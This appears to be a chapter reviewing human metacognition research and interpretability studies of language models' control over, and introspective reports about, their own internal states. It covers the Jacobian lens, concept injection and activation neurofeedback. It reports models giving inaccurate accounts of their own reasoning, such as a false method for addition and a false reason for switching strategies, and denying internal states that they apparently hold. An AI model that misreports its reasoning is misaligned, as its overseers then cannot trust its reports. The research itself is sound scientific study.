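Luck has a large effect on scores in the sugar factory. Buchner and colleagues simulated 5,000 players who hired 900 workers on every turn, whatever the factory did. Over 30 turns they hit the target about 10 times on average, slightly more than real students did. Although the simulated players were identical, some never hit the target and others hit it 29 times. A real student's score must therefore be a fairly poor measure of how well she understands the factory.

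Scores like this make two abilities look less related than they are. Think of each person's score as her true ability plus noise. The *reliability* of a test is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, and researchers can estimate it by giving the test twice and correlating the results. Noise adds to the spread of the scores without making the two abilities vary together any more than before, so the correlation shrinks:

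observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Suppose the true correlation between control and self-knowledge is 0.6, and each test has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation would be 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3. Even if control and self-knowledge were the same ability, the tests would correlate at only 0.5.

A small study may then miss the correlation. With 38 people, as in Bonn, a correlation has to reach about 0.32 to be statistically significant in the usual two-sided test. If the expected value is 0.3, slightly more than half of such studies will find "no significant relationship" between two abilities that are closely related.

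Researchers can recover the 0.6 by dividing 0.3 by 0.5, but only if they know the tests' reliabilities and the noise in one test is unrelated to the noise in the other. If some people are tired and do badly on both tests, the abilities look more related than they are. Unrelated noise can't turn a positive correlation into a negative one, except by chance in a small sample. It therefore doesn't easily explain Berry and Broadbent's ten correlations, which ranged from 0.21 to −0.80 and averaged −0.31, though only one was significantly below zero.

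The correlation also depends on which people are studied. Buchner and colleagues used a statistical method to sort the Bonn students into two groups. Control and answers correlated at −0.73 among 28 students and at 0.61 among the other ten, who had mostly learned either both or neither. The method sorted students by those same two scores, so it probably exaggerates the contrast. Still, someone who saw only the overall correlation of −0.10 could easily have concluded that control and answers were unrelated.

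### Good solutions and false reasons

The invoice assistant changed its method at the right moment and gave a false reason. Something very similar happened in a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, which *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving. They typically found this solution within 45 seconds.

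Most of them said that the idea had just come to them. A psychology professor described a vision of monkeys swinging from trees. When questioned persistently, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Even they may have been guessing. Maier showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the real one, and all of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped.

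In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". This raised the chance that they would later give a related answer, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent, from 10% to 20% on average. When explaining their answers, they tended to say that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

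Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their behaviour with general theories about what causes what, so their explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. An outsider with the same theories should then make the same mistakes, and there is some evidence of this. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. Participants denied that the presence of others had influenced them, and people who only heard about the experiments also predicted no influence.

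The stocking experiment is less convincing than it looks. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may wait to choose until they have seen everything. If so, the order of inspection mattered, and "because it was on the right" would also have been a poor explanation. They also admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Critics object that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. Choosing between identical stockings also takes little control. Maier's experiment is a better parallel to the invoice assistant because people solved a hard problem and then misidentified what had helped them.

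Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got people to explain choices they had never made. People saw two photographs of faces, chose the more attractive one, and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. People missed most of the swaps and explained why they preferred the face they had been handed. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, these explanations did not differ from explanations of real choices in emotion, detail or confidence.

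Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) call this effect choice blindness and present it, in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research. The ball catching is stronger evidence that control and self-knowledge are separate, because people who miss a swap have failed to check that they got what they chose, in addition to lacking self-knowledge.

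People's false beliefs about their choices can also affect what they do next. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people very confidently rejected an outcome they wanted if they had reached it by a wrong action, and that this changed their later preferences. These people trusted their record of the action over the result in front of them, whereas Logan and Crump's typists trusted the screen. Both results make sense if people infer what they did from whatever evidence seems best at the time.

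### When feeling sure decides what to do

Other experiments closely link people's judgements of themselves to their control. In 2008 Janet Metcalfe and Bridgid Finn studied how students choose what to revise. The students saw some word pairs three times in a first round and once in a second, and other pairs once and then three times. By the end they remembered both kinds about equally well, but they felt less sure of the pairs they had seen only once in the first round and chose to study those again. When the students judged their learning after a delay, this mistaken difference in confidence disappeared, and so did their preference for restudying those pairs.

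In 2018, Kobe Desender, Annika Boldt and Nick Yeung reported something similar for decisions. People judged the average colour of a group of shapes. In some groups the average was hard to classify, and in others it was clearer but the individual colours varied a lot. The researchers balanced the two kinds of group so that people were right equally often in both. People were less confident about the groups with varied colours, and when they could get more information before answering, they chose to do so more often for those groups.

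These experiments are strong evidence because they hold performance fixed. In everyday life, someone who looks up an answer is usually both unsure and likely to be wrong, so it is hard to tell which led her to look it up. In the experiments, only how sure people felt differed, and their behaviour changed with it. An earlier, unreported signal could still have produced both the feeling and the choice. Even then, the report and the control would share a source, so they would be more closely connected than they were in the typists.

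The students also acted on wrong judgements. They spent effort on pairs that they knew no worse than the others, much like the students in the first section who stopped too early. So self-judgement and control can be closely connected without either being good. But when they are connected, correcting the judgement can also correct the behaviour, as happened with the delay.

These results may differ from Maier's because people in these studies reported how sure they felt, whereas people in his experiment reported how they had reached a solution. If Shea is right about confidence and Carruthers is right about reasons, we can learn little about one kind of self-report from evidence about the other.

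Control also influences self-knowledge. In 2006 Asher Koriat and colleagues let students decide how long to study each item and then asked how likely they were to remember it. The longer students spent on an item, the less confident they tended to be, apparently because they took the effort as a sign that the item was difficult. But when some items were worth more points, students spent longer on those and were more confident about them. They seem to have interpreted extra study time differently depending on whether they needed it because the item was hard or chose to spend it because the item was worth more.

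In Nelson and Narens's two-level model, monitoring informs control. Koriat's students also learned about their memory from how long they had chosen to study. If an experimenter had fixed the study times, the students would have lost that clue, and their self-knowledge might have worsened even though nobody had interfered with it directly.

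## How far can language models control their own reasoning?

Koriat's students could choose how long to spend on each item, and an experimenter could time them. A language model's control over its reasoning is also easiest to see in its behavior, such as whether it holds back an obvious answer, changes strategy or corrects a mistake. Newer methods let researchers test whether a model can change its activations on request while its text stays the same.

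### Holding back, switching and backtracking

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a test of inhibition much like the Stroop test. They wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked the model to name a country that the sentence does *not* describe. They kept only the 63 items on which the model gave the implied answer with a probability of at least 0.85 when they asked for it, and at most 0.15 when they asked for something else. Because they selected the items this way, the results show that the model can hold back a primed answer, but not how often it succeeds.

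In another of their prompts, the model reads a history of choices between A and B that ends in A, and is told that the latest outcome made it either happy or sad. It must consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with one letter. It answers A after "happy" and B after "sad". This is an easy test of switching because the prompt names both strategies and the model only has to match one to the outcome. Liu and colleagues cite a stricter standard from Fleig-Goldstein, under which a switch counts only if the model would have done worse by keeping its old strategy. The invoice assistant would pass only if adding by hand would have led to more errors, whatever reason it gave for switching.

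Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether Sonnet 4.5 would backtrack after they wrote the beginning of its answer. Sometimes this beginning contained a factual error, such as a wrong capital city, or gave a third person an absurd preference, such as a cost-of-living campaigner who wants higher food prices. The model nearly always corrected itself or ended its turn, and it argued for the wrong option only 3% of the time. Other beginnings committed it to an option it had earlier rejected in a choice with no agreed answer, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. It then argued for that option 88% of the time and ended its turn 11% of the time. I'm not sure this counts as poor control, because staying consistent with its opening words may be a reasonable goal when neither option is wrong.

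Reasoning models, which write a chain of thought, often check their work unprompted. Liu and colleagues report that studies link this reflection to higher accuracy, but they also cite Lu and colleagues, who found that reasoning models can be confidently wrong and that flawed reflection reinforces their errors. Models also get stuck in loops or give answers that contradict their reasoning. The amount of checking is therefore a poor measure of how well a model regulates its effort, since a model may keep rechecking a wrong solution when it would do better to try another method.

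Models have less control over their chains of thought than over their answers. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* finds that they follow instructions about the chain of thought less often than instructions about their outputs. But a model could keep a thought in mind, or fail to, without any sign of it in either text, so researchers also need a way to read its activations.

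### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues developed the *Jacobian lens*, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. The method starts from the effect of slightly changing the activation at one layer and one token. The change passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the model's scores for every word it could produce, at that token and all later ones.

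A single text would give a misleading picture of what the activation represents. The table uses made-up numbers to show what the same nudge might do in four different texts.

| Text | Change in score for "spider" | Change in score for "8" |
|---|---|---|
| A riddle that asks for an animal | 3 | 0 |
| A question about an animal's legs | 1 | 5 |
| A story set in a garden | 2 | 0 |
| A description of an old house | 2 | −1 |
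| Average | 2 | 1 |

In the question about legs, the nudge boosts "8" more than "spider" because the answer is a number. On average across texts, it boosts "spider" more. Averaging therefore separates the concept from its use in one particular text.

The real calculation averages over a thousand text samples of 128 tokens each. For layer ℓ it gives

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the activation in the final layer at the same token or a later one. The fraction is the amount by which the final activation changes for each small change in the earlier one. Since an activation is a list of numbers, J_ℓ is a matrix, and researchers need to compute it only once per layer. To read a new activation h, they multiply it by J_ℓ, which stands in for all the layers that the activation has yet to pass through. They then apply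 the model's own last step:

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

In this formula, norm rescales the numbers, W is the matrix the model always uses to turn final activations into token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives the ranked list.

Each token in the vocabulary thereby gets its own direction at each layer. An activation has fewer numbers than there are directions, so mixing enough of them could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of activations built from only a few directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space part of an actual activation is the nearest such mixture. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in activations, and much of the rest seems to be grammar and bookkeeping.

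The lens covers only words that are single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". Its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they just give the next token. In the layers between, they often name steps that the model never writes down. When Sonnet 4.5 completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the lists. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, swaps like this put the expected new answer first in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Exchanging the "repeat" and "switch" directions also reversed the model's choice between A and B. So the lists show something the model uses, at least much of the time. The J-space also matters for what models report about their thoughts,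 but the question here is whether a model can put something into it on request.

### Holding a thought while copying a sentence

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and they applied the lens partway through "crookedly". "Orange" topped the list in a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared too. Some layers also listed words for thinking, such as "imagine" and "thoughts". In the final layers, the list switched to "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying.

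When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lists at the same point went from "arithmetic" in the earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven", so the model had done the calculation without writing any of it. In a third task, it silently counted the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, the lists included "forty" and nearby numbers such as 39 and 41.

The researchers then ran many trials of each task. For the concepts and the sums, they counted a trial as a success if the target ranked first in the list at any layer and any copied token. The model almost never succeeded without an instruction. When told to think about the target, it succeeded in a substantial share of trials, and larger Claude models tended to succeed more often.

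That comparison overstates the model's control, because the instruction also puts the concept into the prompt. When the prompt mentioned the target without telling the model to do anything with it, the target still headed the list in most trials. Explicitly asking the model to concentrate on it added only a little. This was true even of the sums. Much of the apparent effort to keep citrus fruits in mind may therefore be an effect of the prompt mentioning them. Counting characters was harder, and the results depended heavily on how the request was phrased, with the share of Opus 4.5's top-ranked numbers that were correct ranging from 14% to 56%.

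An experiment that never names the target gives better evidence that the task affects what enters the J-space. The model read the same passage after being asked for either the next word or the next word's part of speech. After the part-of-speech question, "adjective" appeared in the lists at three points in the passage. After the next-word question it never appeared, although the model correctly continued with an adjective. The model used the same grammatical information both times, but the word for it entered the J-space only when the question asked about it.

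This control seems to reach only part of the model's processing. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "python" rose in the lists, but a measure of the programming language based only on the part of the activation outside the J-space hardly moved. They found the same for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters. Real examples of the imagined property moved the outside measure by three to six standard deviations, while the instruction to imagine it moved the measure by about one at most. Similarly, a person looking at a red wall can think of the word "blue" and still see red.

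The J-space also has limited room. Sonnet 4.5 could think about citrus fruits and farm animals together, and words for both often appeared at the same token. When it had to think about citrus fruits while working out the sum, words for the fruits and the answer almost never appeared at the same token. Combining the tasks weakened the answer more than the concept. The answer came near the top of the list at least once in 95% of trials when the sum was the only extra task, and in 72% when the model also had to think about a concept.

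Writing out the steps reduces how much a model has to work out internally. When researchers removed the strongest J-space directions at every token, Sonnet 4.5's score on school maths problems fell much less if it wrote out its working than if it answered directly. Deciding when to write out the steps may therefore be one of the more useful kinds of control a model has.

### Trying not to think of something

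People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more than people given no instruction. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in models, but the wording mattered a lot. Prohibiting a concept, as in "whatever you do, do not think about" it, left it at the top of the list about as often as merely mentioning it did. When the model was told that the concept was irrelevant to its task, the concept topped the list much less often than after a mere mention. This held in every model, although the concept still appeared there more often than when it wasn't mentioned, which was almost never.

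A bare mention of the concept is the fairer comparison because the concept is then in both prompts. Compared with a bare mention, the "irrelevant" wording gives clearer evidence of control than the requests to concentrate, which had barely more effect than the mention itself. This control may not be very deliberate, since models learn to predict text in which many details turn out not to matter, which gives them plenty of practice at setting those details aside.

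The researchers told the assistant and its base model not to think about each of 40 concepts. Both models nearly always failed, with the concept coming near the top of the list at some point. A word beginning with "fail" also came near the top in 93% of the assistant's trials, compared with 17% of the base model's, and "damn" did so in 82%, compared with 30%. Neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call this a trace of metacognition, but acknowledge that the prohibition itself might bring up these words, whether or not the model fails. The experiment can't settle this because the models suppressed the concept in too few trials to allow a comparison.

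If "damn" is a monitoring signal, it didn't help the model suppress anything. Similarly, when the researchers made the model begin with an option it had rejected, "BUT" became prominent in the lists, and the model usually argued for the option anyway.

An experiment with the sentence about croissants and the Louvre suggests one reason why an unwanted concept stays active. Gurnee and colleagues removed the direction for France, the implied concept, in the earlier J-space layers. The model could still name France when they asked for it, but when they asked for a different country, its probability of wrongly saying "France" rose about fivefold. Removing the direction for another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. The model apparently has to keep track of France to avoid saying it, just as a shopper with a peanut allergy has to keep peanuts in mind when she reads a label. Representing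 an unwanted concept may therefore sometimes be part of how a model keeps it out of its answer, rather than a failure of control.

### Thinking about aquariums

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested the same kind of control without the Jacobian lens. He asked Claude models to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He derived a vector for each word from the model's activations when it was about to talk about that concept, then measured how closely the activations aligned with that vector while the model wrote the sentence.

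When Claude Opus 4.1 was told to think about aquariums, its activations about two-thirds of the way through the layers matched "aquariums" much better than when it was told not to. Even with the negative instruction, the match stayed slightly above zero. Every model tested, from the Claude 3 family to Opus 4.1, showed a gap between the two instructions.

Both prompts contain the word "aquariums", so its mention alone can't explain the gap. To test whether positive or negative wording could, Lindsey varied that wording in other sentences. "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" worked about as well as a direct instruction. But the gap was much smaller or absent when he said that he did or didn't often think about aquariums, or that the model would be rewarded or punished if *he* thought about them. The effect therefore depends largely on whether the prompt gives the model itself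 a reason to think about the word.

This seems to conflict with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that telling a model to concentrate on a concept had similar results to telling it not to think about it. The results may differ because Lindsey averaged the strength of the representation over the whole sentence, whereas Gurnee and colleagues checked whether the concept ever topped the list. On their measure, a concept that tops the list at one token counts the same as one that stays active throughout, and Lindsey found that the representations were often strong at a few tokens and weak at the rest.

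The two papers' findings on model size also seem to conflict. Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models were better at bringing a concept to mind, but Lindsey found that older and less capable models usually had a larger gap between the two instructions. That larger gap may not show better control, because the older models may simply have been closer to saying the word. In the Claude 3 models, the representation of "aquariums" lasted into the final layer, where it could affect the next word, while in Opus 4.1 it faded before then.

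### Learning control from feedback

In neurofeedback experiments, a scanner records a person's brain activity, a computer reduces it to a single number, and the person tries to raise or lower that number. For example, someone who is afraid of spiders might try to lower a "fear score" while looking at a picture of one. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

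The researchers used sentences in which someone describes moral or immoral behaviour in the first person. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations over the tokens, measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction, and used a cut-off to turn that score into a label of 0 or 1. For example, if a sentence has two tokens with activations (2, 1) and (4, 3), the average is (3, 2). If the chosen direction is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4, which is above a cut-off of 3, so the label is 1. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

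The researchers then gave the model a prompt with up to 256 labeled sentences, without explaining the labels. Its weights did not change, so it had to work from these examples. The researchers could use the labels to test whether the model could report its activations. In the control task, they instead told it to imitate the examples with label 0 or label 1. Sometimes the model wrote its own sentence, and sometimes the researchers supplied a random one, which might be quite unlike the examples it was supposed to imitate.

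The measure of control was an effect size, the gap between the average score when the model aimed for label 1 and when it aimed for label 0, divided by the typical spread of the scores. If the averages were 3 and 1 and the spread was 2, the effect size would be (3 − 1)/2 = 1. An effect size of zero would mean that the instruction made no difference to the average score.

When the models wrote their own sentences, they could shift their activations in the requested direction, and they did this better with more examples. They did best with the direction that most clearly separated moral from immoral sentences. They also had some success with directions that had no obvious meaning, especially those along which the activations naturally varied a lot. Larger models generally had more control, and control was stronger in deeper layers. Llama-3.1 70B could sometimes push its activations beyond the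 range they reached without instruction.

Much of this is unsurprising, because a model that writes a moral sentence will have the activations that go with moral sentences. The supplied sentences are a better test of whether the model can control its activations directly, since it can't change what they say. The results with these sentences followed the same pattern, but the effects were much smaller, and close to zero in early layers.

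The control was also imprecise. A prompt aimed at one of the directions in which the activations varied most usually shifted them less along that direction than prompts aimed at other directions did. This looks more like a general shift towards a certain kind of sentence than control of one particular quantity.

Lindsey raises an objection that applies even when the researchers replace the model's words with their own sentences. The examples show the model what kind of text to produce, so its activations may shift as a by-product of preparing to write such text, much as someone about to make a joke is already in a joking mood even if another person speaks first. He admits that his own experiment has a similar weakness, although he told the models that they didn't have to write anything about aquariums.

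The objection is hard to rule out for a system that only produces text. It also applies to the Jacobian lens, which detects what the model is disposed to say. But preparing to say something is still processing, and a model that can do it on request, without letting it affect the sentence it is copying, has some control over that processing. The objection matters more for self-knowledge. A model that shifts its activations by preparing to talk about aquariums needs to know about aquariums but not about its activations. Lindsey says that this kind of control may not require introspective awareness.

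## How accurately do language models describe their own states and reasoning?

Language models can get an answer right and then describe a method they didn't use. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer in one word. They found two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other works out only the last digit, and the model seems to have memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

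The researchers then asked the model how it had reached the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same two paths. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers a plausible explanation for the mismatch. Claude learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it has to learn to do sums "in its head" without such text to copy, so the two need not agree. The tracing method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so it may have missed some carrying, though the two paths seem to account for the answer without it.

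The computation Claude doesn't know about here is automatic. Training built both parallel paths into the weights, and they run within a single forward pass whenever such a sum comes up, so Claude didn't consider carrying and decide against it. The model is like the people who catch a ball without knowing what their gaze does. The case therefore shows good arithmetic with poor self-knowledge, but it doesn't show good control. The invoice assistant's false reason for switching methods is a better example of good control with poor self-knowledge.

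The model would probably have described carrying digits however it had computed the sum, since people usually explain addition that way. To find out whether a model's descriptions ever depend on its internal states, researchers have to change a state and see whether the description changes.

### When a self-description counts as introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective only if it meets four criteria. Two of them are that the description must be *accurate*, unlike the story about carrying, and *grounded*, meaning that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is accurate but not grounded, because it learned to say this in training and would say it without inspecting anything.

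*Internality* requires the state to influence the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written. If a researcher steers a model to keep bringing up bread, the model might remark after a few sentences that it seems obsessed with bread, but it could have inferred this from its own text, as any reader could.

The last criterion, *metacognitive representation*, is the hardest to test. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it to say "love". The model naturally begins its answer with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The sentence is true and depends on the internal state in the right way, but the model recognised nothing about itself before producing the word. Lindsey requires the model to register first that it has a thought about love, and to base its report on that.

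Lindsey tests for a metacognitive representation by asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. A tendency to say "love" doesn't by itself lead to the answer "yes", so the model has to do more than put the state into words. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence and says he has not demonstrated the representation itself.

### One trial, step by step

In concept injection, a researcher plants a known state in a model and asks about it. To plant the concept of dust, Lindsey first gives the model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and records its activation just before it replies. He then subtracts the average activation for other words. If an activation had only two numbers, and they were (5, 2) for dust and (3, 2) on average, the difference would be (2, 0). This is the concept vector for dust. He adds a multiple of it to the model's activations at one layer:

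new activation = old activation + strength × concept vector

At a strength of 2, this adds (4, 0).

In the test, Lindsey tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials. He asks whether it detects one on this trial and, if so, what it is about. The injection begins just before the words "Trial 1" and continues while the model answers. The prompt is the same with and without an injection, so the only evidence of an injection is in the model's activations.

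When he injected nothing, Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it detected no injected thought. When he injected the concept of dust, it reported a sense of dust that felt "artificially prominent" and concluded that it was probably an injected thought. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To pass, an answer had to be coherent, claim a detection and name the right concept, and the model had to notice the thought before it mentioned the word. On one failed trial, Opus 4.1 wrote the word "amphitheaters" while denying that it detected anything, and only then reported a thought about amphitheaters, which it could have learned by reading its own answer.

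Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength, and the other Claude models passed fewer. None of the released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. When these models are asked whether they detect an injected thought, a "yes" is therefore much more informative than a "no". For example, if a researcher injects a concept in 100 of 200 trials and the model detects 20 of the injections, all 20 "yes" answers are right, but 80 of the 180 "no" answers are wrong.

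In some of the failures, a state affects what the model says while the model denies having it. After an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 said that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Very strong injections overwhelmed the model instead. After a very strong injection of "dust", it claimed to see a speck of dust.

Lindsey also tested two simpler explanations for the reported detections. If injections made the model more agreeable, it should also say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer is no, but it didn't. Injecting a concept such as dust might also make the model more likely to claim a detection because doing so gives it an opening to mention dust. He therefore tried a prompt that invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was still 18%. He did not check the details the model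 added, such as an injected thought feeling "overly intense", and thinks the model may have made them up.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to everyday self-knowledge, because it concerns what the model meant to say. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread into the activations that preceded the word, the model accepted it as intended. The model seems to have checked the word against a trace of its earlier processing, which the injection had altered. Its error was similar to that of the people who missed the swapped photographs and accepted a choice they had never made.

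### What open models say

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inject concepts into Claude, so they have repeated the experiment on models whose weights are public. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two very large models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. The ranges in the table show how much the results depend on the layer.

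| Model | Study | "Yes" after an injection | "Yes" and the right concept | "Yes" without an injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Lindsey | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3 235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Macar and colleagues | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, base model | Macar and colleagues | about 40% | – | 42.3% |

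The base model answers "yes" more often than the assistant built from it, but it does so equally often whether or not there is something to detect. Macar and colleagues also tested OLMo 3.1 32B at several stages of its training. It could tell the two kinds of trial apart only after training on pairs of better and worse answers, not after the earlier training to imitate good answers.

In small models, even a clear gap between trials with and without an injection can mislead. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections push Llama 3.1 8B towards "yes" whatever the question. This effect correlated almost perfectly (0.999) with the effect on a factual question whose answer is no. A better test for such models is to ask which of several sentences the researcher disturbed, because a bias towards "yes" doesn't help them answer. Models with two or three billion parameters did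 this reliably, while those with one billion did no better than chance.

### Detecting an injection after it has ended

In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection was still running while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B processed a first exchange, whose wording they had fixed in advance. They then removed the injection and asked the model whether there had been one. A model stores some of its computations on earlier text to avoid repeating them. Since the text held no clue about the injection, the model could only draw on these stored computations.

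The model initially showed almost no sign of detecting an injection. Its probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt included an explanation of how a model could draw on its stored computations, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

The model already had the signal but mostly failed to express it. Shortly before the last layers, its processing leaned strongly towards "yes" after an injection, but the final two or three layers reduced this. Lederman and Mahowald saw something similar in trials where their models answered "no". In the middle layers, the injection often made "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no". Macar and colleagues suspect that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations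 associated with refusing requests, detections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. So a model that denies an injection may well have a monitoring signal that it doesn't report.

The results also depend on the prompt in ways that are hard to reconcile with careful self-inspection. The Qwen model's best accuracy, 84%, came from a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient, preceded by meaningless filler text. The explanation that helped Qwen lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Injections also shifted the model's answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points, and in some conditions by more than they shifted its answers to the question about injections. Part of the effect may be that an injection shifts any answer the model is uncertain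 about.

### Noticing that something is odd

Lederman and Mahowald accept that models can detect injections, but argue that they don't detect *what* was injected. When Qwen3 235B claimed a detection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" in 75% of cases. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The models' wrong answers were common, concrete and pleasant things, rather than concepts resembling the injected one. If the models had partly identified the injected concept, their mistakes should have resembled it, as someone who half hears "bread" might guess "bed" or "toast".

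Models sometimes name the injected concept correctly because an injection tends to make them talk about that concept anyway. Once a model has said "yes" and has to name something, the injection can supply the word. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by stopping the injection when the model began to answer. The model then named the concept correctly much less often, but still detected injections about as well. When the injection continued, wrong guesses came early in the answer and correct ones came later, so the injection may need time to override wrong guesses such as "apple".

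They also replaced the model's opening "Ok.", which came before the question, with the concept's name, such as "Bread." This helped the model name the injected concept more than it helped it detect an injection. At the layers with the largest gains, Qwen's rate of correct names rose by 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by 11.4.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have evidence to the contrary. They gave their model a list of nine concepts and read its choice from a layer just before the end. It picked "programming" correctly 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never picked "cats" or "bread" when those were the answer. Lederman and Mahowald respond that an injection can make a concept more probable without the model recognising that something happened to it. On that reading, the model picks "death" because the injection made that answer more probable, not because it detected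 the concept in its own state. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so correctly naming a concept is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than correctly detecting an injection. Lindsey has a similar view of his own results. He thinks the model's ability to notice an injection needs explaining, but finds it unsurprising that it can then name the concept.

But Lederman and Mahowald also found problems with models' apparent ability to notice injected concepts. They injected a concept into one model and asked it whether another model had an injected thought. The model should say no, since the injection is in its own activations and it has no information about the other model's. At many layers, it said "yes" about the other model as often as it did about itself. At those layers, injections appear to make the model more likely to say "yes" to questions about injected thoughts,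 regardless of which model the question is about.

At other layers, Qwen said "yes" more often about itself, and Lederman and Mahowald base their case for introspection on those layers. Even there, in 29% of trials in one setting, it claimed to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its detection rate in the same setting. An effect specific to its own state seems to remain after allowing for this readiness to agree, but it is much smaller than the raw detection rate suggests.

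Their account resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. The model can detect that its processing is unusual, but it guesses at the content.

### The circuits behind "yes"

Macar and colleagues, who include Lindsey, looked for the parts of a model that produce these reports. They found that Gemma 3 27B has components, which they call gates, that make "no" its default answer when it is asked about an injection. Components in earlier layers, which they call evidence carriers, respond to injections and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these suppress the same gates. This arrangement would explain why the model so rarely reports an injection that didn't happen, since it answers "no" unless the gates are suppressed. The model names concepts with largely separate components in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detecting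 an injection and naming the concept are separable.

They also tested whether detection depends on a single direction in the activations, with some concepts just happening to push the model towards "yes". If it did, the difference between two concepts could trigger a detection when added or when subtracted, but not both. Both worked for 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, so the model seems to respond to departures from normal along several directions.

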